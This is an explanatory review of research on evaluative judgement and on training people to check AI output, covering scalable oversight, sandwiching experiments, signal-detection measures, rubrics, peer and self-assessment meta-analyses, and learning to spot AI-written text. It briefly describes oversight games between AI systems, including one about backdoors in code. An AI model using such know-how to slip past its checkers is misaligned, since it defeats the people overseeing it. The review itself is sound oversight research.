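# Training people to check AI output: what research on evaluative judgement shows and where it stops

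## Evaluative judgement, AI oversight and how checking is measured

Evaluative judgement is the capability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and that of others. The term is used in research on higher education. Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues (2018) traced its history in *Developing evaluative judgement* and argued that universities should make the capability a goal of their teaching, since graduates will have to improve their work when nobody is marking it any more. A student uses evaluative judgement, well or badly, when deciding that an essay is finished. An engineer also uses it when deciding to accept code that an AI system wrote.

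Bearman, Tai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* that the capability has two components, understanding what quality consists of in a kind of work and judging a particular piece of it. Either can fail without the other. A tired reviewer who knows what a sound clinical trial looks like may still approve a bad one, and a careful reviewer who doesn't know what to look for may never notice that the same trial lacks a control group.

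How experts judge quality is harder to pin down. Bearman and colleagues draw on the Australian education researcher Royce Sadler, whose *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989) deals with judgements that rest on many criteria at once. A marker can assess each criterion separately and add up the results, but Sadler stressed another way of judging, in which partly separated criteria merge into "a kind of gestalt" and the assessor places the whole on a single scale of quality without a formal rule for combining them. Bearman and colleagues add that beginners tend to rely on set criteria, such as those in a rubric (a written list of criteria with descriptions of levels of quality), and judge more holistically as they gain expertise. Part of what experts know about quality is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully write it down.

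If that is right, checkers are harder to train and certify. An expert who cannot list the reasons for a verdict cannot turn them into a checklist for trainees, and an outsider cannot tell from the verdict alone whether it came from skill or mood.

Bearman and colleagues applied evaluative judgement to generative AI. In their account, students can judge what a system such as ChatGPT produces and how they work with it, including whether a prompt was any good and whether to use the tool at all. They say students can also have the system assess their judgements, then decide whether its assessment has merit. They describe the paper as conceptual, and they did not train anyone or compare a trained group with an untrained one. Their figures on students come from surveys. In one, about a third of the UK respondents did not know how often the AI was making things up. That is a decent reason to want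 training, but it doesn't show whether training works. They also describe judging quality as a uniquely human capability, a claim they don't test and their argument doesn't need.

In the educational idea of evaluative judgement, as Bearman and colleagues describe it, a judgement is good when the judge can defend it by the accepted standards of the field, and they resist reducing it to yes or no. This suits their example of a birthday sonnet, where the AI system handles the rhyme and metre and the person who asked for the poem decides whether it works. But an overseer, meaning a person who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's output, also has to be right. Someone who approves a change to a payroll system can give an entirely defensible account of why it looked fine, and the staff may still go unpaid.

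### Scalable oversight

The research problem that overseers face is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical problems. It arises when a designer has a good way to tell right behaviour from wrong, such as asking a person, but using it often would take too much time or money. The paper's example is an office cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers and put aside stray phones. The office staff could settle every doubtful case, but the robot can't keep asking them, so it has to learn to behave well from a limited number of answers.

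In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Supervisors of such systems may not know the right answer, however often they are asked. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists two obstacles, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate.

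The name also covers proposed solutions. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, uses it in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* for strategies in which AI helps humans evaluate AI. He argues that models take on harder tasks as they improve, but the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with medical advice, an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A person with no clinical training might have to approve a model's answer to a patient's question about combining two drugs. The answer is fluent, explains a mechanism and gives a maximum dose. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician has, along with a great deal of outdated and debunked material, and the approver could not have written any of the answer herself. She can ask the question in several different ways and accept only what stays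 the same each time, which is roughly the tactic that Bowman and colleagues suggest as a first attempt. This would catch a model that is guessing, but not one that has learned the wrong dose from a popular and mistaken source.

AI companies have a related problem with their own code, but they are short of attention more than skill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam can presumably read code well enough, so his remark fits their argument that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. People who have the skill to check but no time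 to use it will still miss errors, and training in judgement would do little to help them.

The skill gap is widening too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks it with the time horizon, which is how long skilled professionals need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty and that the models usually finish much faster. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer. Half of a model's attempts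 at the horizon fail, and an overseer who checked such work by redoing it would need about as long as a skilled professional, so checking this way takes longer as the horizon rises.

Models are improving fast on tasks whose answers a program can check, but they do less well on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America describes two of METR's trials. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason, for now, not to hand all of the judging to another model.

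### Above, level with or below the producer

A marker of student essays and the approver of the drug advice both exercise evaluative judgement, but they differ in where they stand relative to whoever, or whatever, produced the work. A judge stands above the producer if she could have done the work better herself, like a senior doctor reading a student's case notes. She stands level with the producer if the two could have swapped places, as in most peer review, and below if she could not have produced the work herself.

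Bowman and colleagues develop an experimental design that Cotra proposed and called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the result at the end of each round. The experts supply a known answer, which an overseer at work usually lacks. A known answer is an independently established verdict against which a judgement can be scored.

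In most university practice, the person judging the work is at or above the level of the person who produced it. Teachers are above their students, students who review each other's drafts are at roughly the same level, and in self-assessment the judge and the producer are the same person. Students also look at work far better than their own when a teacher hands out exemplars, which are samples that illustrate a given level of quality, but the teacher has already decided how good those samples are. Without the teacher's judgement, the student would be in the same position as the drug-advice approver.

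A person's position relative to a model depends on the task. A programmer may be better than a model at deciding what her own product should do, about as good at writing routine functions, and much worse at the cryptography the product relies on. A single change to the code can involve all three.

Success at oversight is also a matter of degree. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between two players of unequal capability. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the difference in ratings predicts how often the overseer wins. A player's rating at a given game rises with general capability, except at the bottom of the range, where the player is too weak for the task, and at the top, where more capability adds nothing. The players were AI systems in games such as Mafia and one about backdoors in code, so the results don't establish how steeply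 a human checker's success falls as the capability gap grows.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

To measure how well someone checks, researchers need a batch of outputs already known to be faulty or sound. The checker flags the ones she thinks are faulty. Her hit rate is the share of faulty outputs she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she flags. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100% and would get a perfect score in an experiment where every item contains a planted error.

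Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well the checker tells faulty from sound output apart from any general readiness to flag. The theory treats each output as leaving the checker with an impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. Sound outputs give impressions that scatter around one average, and faulty outputs give impressions that scatter around a higher one. The checker flags whatever exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in units of the scatter:

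d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 20% becomes about −0.84. A checker whose two rates are equal has a d' of zero, because she flags good work as often as bad work.

Suppose a checker flags 60% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones before taking a course. Afterwards she flags 75% of the faulty ones and about 34% of the sound ones. Her d' was 0.25 + 0.84, or 1.09, before the course and 0.67 + 0.41 after it, which is also about 1.09 using unrounded values. She catches more errors because she has become more suspicious, but she is no better at telling good outputs from bad. The table applies her rates to a batch of 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and adds a checker who did improve.

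| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Faulty outputs caught (of 20) | Sound outputs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 12 | 16 |
| After, more suspicious | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | 15 | 27 |
| After, more sensitive | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 15 | 16 |

The suspicious checker now gives the right verdict on 68 outputs out of 100, down from 76. The change was in her threshold, which signal detection theory also measures, using the criterion c, or minus half the sum of the two z-values. Her c fell from 0.29, meaning she was somewhat reluctant to flag outputs, to −0.13, meaning she was somewhat eager to flag them.

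An employer may still want checkers to be more suspicious. In this batch, more suspicious checkers catch three more errors and raise eleven more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about four times as bad as a needless second look. But telling people to flag anything doubtful might achieve the same result in a minute, without a course.

Estimating d' precisely also takes a fair number of items. If one person checks 20 faulty and 20 sound outputs, the standard error of her d' is about 0.4, roughly the difference between 1.09 and 1.52. A short test can therefore provide some information about a group of trainees but very little about any one of them. The formula also can't be used directly when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so analysts have to move those rates slightly away from the extremes by some convention.

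### Calibration and transfer

Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and how often the judge is right. Of all the verdicts that a well-calibrated checker gives with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are correct. If only seven in ten are, she is overconfident by 20 points. For an overseer this matters because confidence decides which outputs get a second look. It is separate from sensitivity. On a batch that is half faulty, someone who tosses a coin for every verdict and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. (Educators often use the word differently. When Bearman and colleagues write of students calibrating their judgements, they mean comparing them with those of teachers, peers and AI systems.)

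Any training should also be assessed for how far its effects transfer to other tasks. Near transfer is the use of a trained skill on tasks much like the training tasks, as when someone who practised on faulty spreadsheets finds the faults in new spreadsheets. Far transfer is its use on very different tasks, such as checking a legal brief. The theory of evaluative judgement gives some reason to expect little far transfer, because knowing what makes a good spreadsheet does not teach a person what makes a good brief. Tai and colleagues tie evaluative judgement to knowledge of quality in a particular problem space, and Bearman and colleagues hold that it "must therefore always be contextualised".

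AI oversight adds a gap between training and use that has little to do with subject matter. A trainer can score practice only on work with known answers, which usually means that someone more expert than the producer could judge the work or a program could test it. Overseers will often have to check work where neither is possible, even if they trained on spreadsheets and are still checking spreadsheets.

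## How students are taught to judge quality

Universities have trained people to judge work for decades, and the teacher's mark gives them something close to a known answer to train with. A student can judge an essay, compare that judgement with the teacher's and try to judge the next one better. This teaches good judgement only if the teacher judges well, which most of the research assumes.

Tai and colleagues list five common ways of developing evaluative judgement: exemplars, rubrics, peer assessment, self-assessment and feedback on students' own judgements. Rubrics are the most written about, appearing in 63 of the 92 publications covered by *Elements for understanding and fostering self-assessment of learning artifacts in higher education* (2024), while exemplars appear in 31. Teachers often use several methods in the same course, so researchers struggle to say which of them helped.

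### Exemplars

A teacher who uses exemplars might hand out six of last year's reports, from poor to excellent, without the marks. The students decide which reports are better and explain why. Then the teacher reveals the marks, and the class argues about where their ranking differs from the teacher's. If the exercise works, the students learn what a good report looks like, including some things the teacher knows but could not have written down.

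Bouwer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison* that handing out examples is not enough, because students have to analyse them rather than copy them. Several experiments they cite suggest that comparing examples is a good way to analyse them. Gentner and colleagues (2003) gave business undergraduates two negotiation scenarios. Students who compared the scenarios were more than twice as likely to use the negotiation strategy in them as students who analysed each one separately. Lin-Siegler and colleagues (2015) showed one group of sixth-graders stories of contrasting quality and another group only good stories. The children who saw the contrast wrote better stories and judged more accurately what needed improving in their own.

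Kok and colleagues (2013) studied a task closest to the overseer's. Medical students who had compared images of disease with normal images did better on a later diagnosis test than those who had studied only the diseased ones. The test measured their judgement against a fact, whether the patient had the disease, and not against a teacher's taste. The normal images probably helped because someone who has seen only diseased lungs can't know which features are signs of disease and which are normal.

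Mombaers and colleagues, however, found in *Learning from compa(i)ring exemplars* that students learned about the genre of argumentative texts from examples, but did not seem to learn more by comparing the examples than by studying them one after another. Knowing about a genre is also not enough to be able to judge a text in it.

### Rubrics and Sadler's objection

Most rubrics are grids, with a row for each criterion and a cell describing each level of quality. The student reads an essay, picks the best-fitting cell in each row and often adds up the points. She compares the essay with these descriptions, so she doesn't need a second essay. Teachers hope that she will learn what they look for and apply the same standard every time.

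Rubric descriptions are clearest to people who already partly understand them. A student has to learn to tell the levels apart, recognise them in work and apply them to her own. *Elements for understanding and fostering self-assessment of learning artifacts in higher education* suggests that low accuracy in some studies may come from giving students a rubric and nothing else. In a passage quoted in Faculty Focus' *Why Doesn't Teacher Feedback Improve Student Performance?* (2012), Sadler uses the example of coherence. He asks whether students can recognise high and low levels of it in particular works, and whether some notice it but call it something else, such as "linked together".

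Better teaching might fix that, but Sadler's larger objection is to the rubrics themselves. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) argues that criteria fixed in advance cannot fully capture the quality of complex work without a single correct answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria worth six points each. An essay with a superb argument in careless prose gets 6, 6, 3 and 3, or 18 points. A dull but competent essay gets four fives, or 20, even though the marker thinks the first essay is much better. Sadler found, in conversations with academics, that markers in this position commonly adjust the scores on the criteria until the total matches the grade they think is right. Some beginners decide on the total first and then divide the points among the criteria.

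He describes other anomalies. Two markers may agree on a grade but disagree about the criteria it was supposedly based on. Criteria that looked separate on paper turn out to overlap once marking starts, and teachers in the same field use different lists for the same kind of work. Sometimes a marker realises that an essay's quality depends on something missing from the list. She can't count it without breaking an implicit promise to the students, who had good reason to think the list was complete.

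Sadler explains that any list is only a sample of the criteria that could matter. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he once collected more than 50 from such lists and thought he could have found more. He proposes a strict test of whether a list is sufficient. The list fails if anyone can find an outstanding piece of work that does not excel on every criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion but still not very good. The second kind of failure is more worrying for someone checking AI output against a list, because an answer could satisfy every criterion and still be wrong.

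Sadler describes the anomalies but doesn't count how often they occur. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that each piece of work has a "true" grade, which a marker can approach either by scoring criteria or by judging the whole. Yet he opens the paper by stating that there is no independent way to validate teachers' judgements. If so, when the rubric and the marker's overall impression disagree, we can't tell which is wrong. The rubric may have missed an exceptional quality in the work, or the marker may have been swayed by a good first paragraph.

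He makes an exception for some technical work where the criteria fully define quality. A method for solving a class of problems, for example, has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. Much AI-written code is like this, though these criteria don't cover whether it was the right code to write.

### Criteria against comparison

Bouwer and colleagues tested the two approaches with 40 second-year business students at a university college in Flanders. The students, nearly all native Dutch speakers, had to write a five-paragraph essay in English. They first spent 30 minutes judging essays from the previous year. The researchers had picked ten whose grades covered the full range from very low to very high.

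Twenty students, assigned at random, scored the essays one at a time, from 0 to 6, on content and structure, grammar, coherence and vocabulary. The other twenty saw the essays in pairs and chose the better one overall, a method called comparative judgement. They could consult the same criteria but did not have to score them, so the experiment compares two ways of using criteria more than it compares using criteria with not using them. Students in both groups could comment on strengths and weaknesses. Then everyone had up to 90 minutes to write.

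The two groups judged about equally consistently. Reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the comparisons and averaged 0.80 for the criteria scores, but these are different statistics, so a small gap between them means little. In half an hour, people in the comparison group compared about ten pairs each, at an average of 2.9 minutes per pair, while those in the criteria group scored about five essays each, at 5.6 minutes per essay.

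The groups also noticed different things. When students wrote about weaknesses, the comparison group mentioned content and structure 76% of the time, against 57% in the criteria group. The criteria group more often mentioned grammar (32% against 13%) and vocabulary (31% against 10%). People who have to score grammar will naturally look for grammar mistakes, but the difference matters for anyone writing a checklist for overseers, who may focus on whatever is easiest to score.

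To find out whether the exercise had improved the students' own writing, nine assessors compared the new essays in pairs, 336 times in all. Bouwer and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If two essays have scores a and b, the chance that an assessor prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The comparison group's essays averaged 0.24 and the criteria group's −0.38, on a scale where essays with equal scores each win half the time and a larger gap favours the higher-scoring essay more. At this gap, an assessor would prefer a typical essay from the comparison group about 65% of the time. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, which would be worth having if it were real. With 20 students in each group, it may well be due to chance (p = 0.21), and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.0. Bouwer and colleagues calculated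 that they would have needed at least 98 students per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The researchers had no group that wrote without seeing examples, because they thought it unethical to withhold a learning opportunity. The experiment therefore can't show whether either exercise helped. The researchers knew last year's grades for all ten essays, but the evidence of validity they report is a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' verdicts. Students who shared a mistaken idea of a good essay could have agreed just as closely, so the correlation doesn't show that they judged the essays accurately. At the end, students in the comparison group confirmed that they had missed having a clear sign of whether their choices were right.

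### Peer assessment

In peer assessment, a student reads a classmate's work, gives it a grade, comments, or both, and usually gets the same in return. She compares the work with the criteria and, whether or not anyone asks her to, with her own attempt at the same task. Teachers hope that seeing faults in other people's work will help her see the ones she overlooks in her own.

In *Beyond feedback* (2009), Sadler objects that ordinary feedback consists of telling students about their work. A teacher writes "This does not follow logically from what goes before" in the margin, but a student who can't see the gap in the logic can't act on the comment. The teacher can see it because she has judged hundreds of pieces of work, and has learned from them how widely quality varies and that two quite different pieces can be equally good. Sadler wants students to have as much of this experience as resources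 allow, and sees peer assessment as the main way to provide it.

Faculty Focus, a publication for university teachers, describes how Sadler teaches this in class. Each student gets somebody else's paper and judges its overall quality without any criteria. The student then justifies the judgement in 50 words, describing properties of the work without praise or blame, and finally writes advice for the author. Sadler adds a paper of his own to the pool, so one student assesses his work.

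Researchers have pooled many studies of peer assessment in meta-analyses, which express the effect as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. At a g of 0.21, the average student in the treated group scores higher than about 58% of the untreated group.

*When students assess each other* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) breaks down the results of Double and colleagues (2020) by subgroup. The estimated effect of peer assessment was 0.21 in higher education, 0.41 in primary schools and 0.44 in secondary schools, though the differences between levels were not statistically significant. Peer assessment did better than both no assessment (0.31) and assessment by a teacher (0.27), but had no significant advantage over self-assessment.

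A larger synthesis, *Effects of self-assessment and peer-assessment interventions on academic performance* (Yan, Lao and colleagues, 2022), combined 626 effect sizes from 175 studies and found a much higher figure for peer assessment, 0.606. Part of the gap probably comes from which studies were included. Double and colleagues used only studies with a control group, while Yan, Lao and colleagues also accepted studies that tested the same students before and after. Those studies gave larger effects, as one would expect, because students tend to improve over a term regardless of the intervention. The lower figure is the safer guide for anyone deciding whether to pay for such training.

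These numbers measure academic performance, such as a later test or essay, rather than judgement, and students can improve their own work without becoming better judges. Bouwer and colleagues mention a study of design students by Bartholomew and colleagues (2018), in which those who assessed each other's work by comparison did better than those who only shared and discussed it. The students said they liked getting inspiration from the variety of examples. Borrowing a good idea from a classmate can improve a student's grade, but it won't help them decide whether an unfamiliar report is sound.

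Peer assessment also combines giving and receiving assessments, and only giving them is practice in judging. Lundstrom and Baker (2009) separated the two and found that students' writing improved more when they assessed a peer's work than when a peer assessed theirs. This gives some support to the idea that judging teaches something, though they again measured students' writing rather than their judgement.

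### Self-assessment

In self-assessment, students judge their own drafts. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness*, divide the process into choosing criteria, getting outside feedback, reflecting on the work, and revising the judgement. Students compare the draft with the standard they are aiming for and try to bring it up to that standard. Eventually they are supposed to do this without help.

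Students find it hard to judge their own work well. Sadler points out that they look partly at the work they handed in and partly at the work they meant to write. An overseer reading an AI system's report doesn't have this problem, unless she wrote a long prompt and reads the report in light of what she intended.

Yan, Wang and colleagues pooled 98 effect sizes from 26 studies in higher education and found that self-assessment had an overall effect of 0.455 on academic performance. That would put the average student who practised self-assessment ahead of about two-thirds of those who didn't. But 26.5% of the effects were negative. Yan, Lao and colleagues found a higher average effect, 0.585, in a larger collection, and 22.79% of those effects were negative, according to *Elements for understanding and fostering self-assessment of learning artifacts in higher education*. Self-assessment seems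 to help on average, but a teacher who introduces it can't count on an improvement.

Yan, Wang and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the successful studies from the unsuccessful ones. The only feature that made a significant difference was whether someone else also gave the students feedback on their performance. The average effect was 0.664 with this feedback and 0.213 without it, and the lower figure was not significantly different from zero. Training the students in self-assessment made almost no difference (0.477 with training, 0.446 without). Studies that used written criteria had a higher average effect than those that didn't (0.503 against −0.154), but only two studies had no written criteria.

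For the feedback result, Yan, Wang and colleagues counted feedback on students' work, such as a teacher's comments on an essay, but excluded feedback on how well students had assessed themselves. Comments on an essay help students write better essays even without self-assessment, so some of the difference between 0.664 and 0.213 could come from the feedback rather than the self-assessment.

In *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing*, Huisman and colleagues (2019) found that, across 24 studies, peer feedback improved university students' writing much more than no feedback and somewhat more than self-assessment. Their estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the advantage over self-assessment runs from 0.01 to 0.64.

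| Meta-analysis | Method | Compared with | Effect on students' own work (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double and colleagues, in Clearing House Unterricht | Peer assessment, higher education | Control groups | 0.21 |
| Yan, Lao and colleagues (2022) | Peer assessment | Control groups or earlier scores | 0.606 |
| Yan, Lao and colleagues (2022) | Self-assessment | Control groups or earlier scores | 0.585 |
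| Yan, Wang and colleagues | Self-assessment, higher education | Control groups or earlier scores | 0.455 |
| Huisman and colleagues | Peer feedback on university writing | No feedback | 0.91 |
| Huisman and colleagues | Peer feedback on university writing | Self-assessment | 0.33 |

### Feedback on students' own judgements

One way to teach students to judge quality is to have them mark their own work, then comment on their judgement as well as the work. For example, a student hands in an essay that she thinks deserves 70. The teacher gives it 58 and explains that the literature review, which the student was proud of, summarises the sources without comparing them. If they do this often enough, the gap between the two marks should shrink. The same method works for peer assessment, where Sadler recommends that teachers hold back from directing students and instead give feedback on the quality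 of the students' comments.

Of the five methods, this one is closest to what an overseer would need, because it compares a judgement directly with a standard. (Calibration training, which does this with known answers and many repetitions, has its own research literature.) The meta-analyses contain little evidence on this method. The most relevant comparison in Yan, Wang and colleagues is between studies that gave students an explicit chance to revise their self-assessments, which had an average effect of 0.594, and the rest, which averaged 0.304. The difference was not significant, and the outcome was still academic performance.

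Students may learn to predict their teacher's marks instead of learning to judge quality. A student who has worked out that Dr Jones likes long bibliographies will predict Dr Jones's marks more accurately, so her judgement will seem to improve. Changing the marker would test whether it has. If her accuracy drops when Dr Smith takes over, she had mostly learned what Dr Jones likes.

### How closely students agree with teachers

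Another line of research does look at judgement, usually by measuring how close the scores students give their own work are to an expert's, typically a teacher's. *How Accurate Are Our Students?* (León, Panadero and García-Martínez, 2023) covers 160 articles with data from 29,352 participants. Students were more accurate when they received feedback, knew more about the subject and had more experience of assessing themselves.

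*Student self-assessment in higher education* (Falchikov and Boud, 1989) found that students' marks for their own work were closer to their teachers' marks in advanced courses and in better-designed studies. The advanced students may have learned to judge quality, or they may just have known more, and a comparison between courses can't distinguish the two. Weaker students may also have dropped out before reaching the advanced courses.

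People's assessments of themselves agree only moderately with their measured performance. Li and Zhang (2021), in *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, combined 67 studies of language learners, with more than 68,500 participants. The correlation between self-assessment and measured performance was 0.466, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It varied with whether the learners had training and what criteria they used.

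Students' marks for their peers' work match teachers' marks more closely than their marks for their own work do. Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000), Li and colleagues (2016) and Sanchez and colleagues (2017) found correlations of 0.69, 0.63 and 0.68, respectively, between peers' and teachers' marks. It may be easier to judge someone else's essay than one's own, but the comparison is rough because these studies cover different students and tasks from Li and Zhang's.

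A correlation can also miss some kinds of error. A student who gives every essay 15 points more than the teacher has a correlation of 1 with the teacher, but would pass many bad essays. In signal detection terms, she can tell good essays from bad ones as well as the teacher can, but her threshold for passing them is too low. An overseer with the same habit would approve faulty work even if her scores correlated perfectly with the experts' scores.

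A correlation between students' and teachers' marks is also hard to judge without knowing how closely teachers agree with each other. If two teachers mark the same essays independently and their marks correlate at 0.5 because each makes separate errors, then even a student who saw the true quality of every essay would correlate with either teacher at only √0.5, or about 0.71, under the usual assumptions of test theory. Peers at 0.68 would be nearly as good as anyone could be. If the teachers correlated at 0.9, the ceiling would be 0.95 and the peers would have a lot left to learn. Errors that students and teachers share have the opposite effect. If both overrate fluent prose, the correlation will rise without the students' marks being any more accurate.

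A teacher's mark is a reasonable target for an essay, if Sadler is right that nothing more authoritative exists. But where work can be plainly wrong, the mark is a weaker standard than a known answer, because training students to agree with experts teaches them to catch only the errors that experts catch.

Eva and Regehr suggested in 2008 that people should stop asking how to improve self-assessment, since hundreds of studies had produced the answer "You cannot". This seems too strong, because León and colleagues find that the accuracy of self-assessment varies with feedback and experience. But variation across studies is weak evidence that a particular course would help. A better test would randomly assign people to training or no training, then have both groups judge new work whose quality had been established independently.

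Such tests were rare in 2021, when a team studying the reflective diaries of first-year students on a built environment course wrote that there was little evidence about which approaches develop evaluative judgement, or about how to study them. The team read about 290 pages of diaries and concluded that some tasks reveal evaluative judgement even though they weren't designed to. This finding helps researchers study evaluative judgement, but the team did not set out to show that keeping a diary improves it.

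A newer synthesis barely changes the picture. Yan, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analytical review of the effects of self-assessment and peer-assessment interventions*, looked beyond grades to learning strategies and feelings, using 353 effect sizes from 75 studies. They included accuracy of self-evaluation, but pooled it with critical thinking, concentration, mental load and other outcomes in a category called "(meta)cognitive strategies". For that category, the effect of self-assessment was 0.46 overall, 0.77 where students received feedback and 0.23 where they did not. The effect of peer assessment was 0.48, but fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print studies that found something. The pooled figures don't separate better judgement from better concentration. The review came out in June 2026, but its last search for studies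 was in April 2022, nearly eight months before the release of ChatGPT.

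## Learning from known answers

A teacher's mark arrives days or weeks after the essay, and it is only a judgement. Some tasks give faster and more certain feedback. For example, a medical student who reads an X-ray from a training set can find out within seconds whether the patient had the disease.

Quick feedback helps a learner work out which part of her thinking to change. Suppose a trainee checks thirty spreadsheets and approves the seventh because its totals look plausible. If she hears straight away that it was faulty, she can reopen it, find the column that the formula counts twice, and look for that error next time. If she hears three months later that four of the thirty were faulty, she has reason to worry more but learns little about what to look for.

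### When practice produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed.

They treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up a memory that supplies the answer. Such judgements deserve trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that are associated with the outcome, and the person must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

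Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults. The researchers then wrote a course for new nurses, so tacit knowledge can sometimes be made explicit and taught.

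Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so stock pickers have nothing reliable to learn however long they practise. Kahneman met the same problem when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Feedback can't create skill where there are no cues, and it may not reduce people's confidence either.

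Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and his hunches kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach the wrong lesson "wicked".

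All this concerns intuition, which an overseer doesn't need when she reruns a calculation. But she has to decide which calculations to rerun, and people often skip even easy checks. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Between half and 90% of students, depending on the university, say the ball costs 10 cents. They would catch the error if they added the two prices, which would come to $1.20.

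### Spotting AI-written text

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested immediate feedback on the task of telling human text from AI text. They took passages from a varied collection of Czech writing and had GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. This produced 672 pairs of short texts, each with a human continuation and a machine one of about 100 words. 255 native Czech speakers each looked at 17 pairs and said which text a human had written. About half the participants learned after every pair whether they were right. The others saw only their overall result at the end.

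People with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time (95% interval 62.2–67.7%), and people without it 55.5% of the time (52.0–58.4%). Guessing would give 50%. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial for people with feedback, but didn't rise for people without it.

Choosing between two texts also means that participants can't improve their scores just by becoming more suspicious, because exactly one text in each pair comes from the machine. For choices of this kind, sensitivity is d' = √2 × z(proportion correct), which is about 0.55 with feedback and 0.20 without. Both figures are low, but the gain is a real improvement in telling the texts apart.

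Much of the improvement seems to have come from dropping mistaken beliefs about AI writing. Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. They also seem to have expected AI writing to be stiff and formal. Feedback weakened these beliefs. A few people in the group without feedback were wrong so consistently that they were probably following a bad rule that nobody had corrected. How often participants used AI in daily life made no significant difference to their accuracy, as one would expect if people learn little from seeing AI text without being told the right answers.

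The results for confidence are more dramatic but harder to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 7, the groups were about equally confident on average (4.19 with feedback, 4.30 without). Without feedback, people did worse the more confident they were, and at their most confident they did worse than chance. With feedback this pattern disappeared, and confident answers were more often right. Milička and colleagues call this better calibration. But ratings on a 7-point scale can't be compared directly with the percentage of correct answers, and in their main statistical model the link between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). It is safer to conclude that feedback stopped people from doing worse as their confidence rose.

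The participants were identifying which text a human wrote, not judging quality. The researchers had told GPT-4o that its text did not need to be factually correct. Someone who learned to pick the clumsier text as the human one would have scored better without learning to tell which text was better or whether it was true.

The cues may not last, either. The texts came from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and later models write differently. Clark and colleagues (2021) found that people were worse at detecting text from GPT-3 than from GPT-2. The experiment by Milička and colleagues shows learning within one sitting, but they did not test their trained participants on a second model or retest them later.

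### Forecasting, where the answers come late

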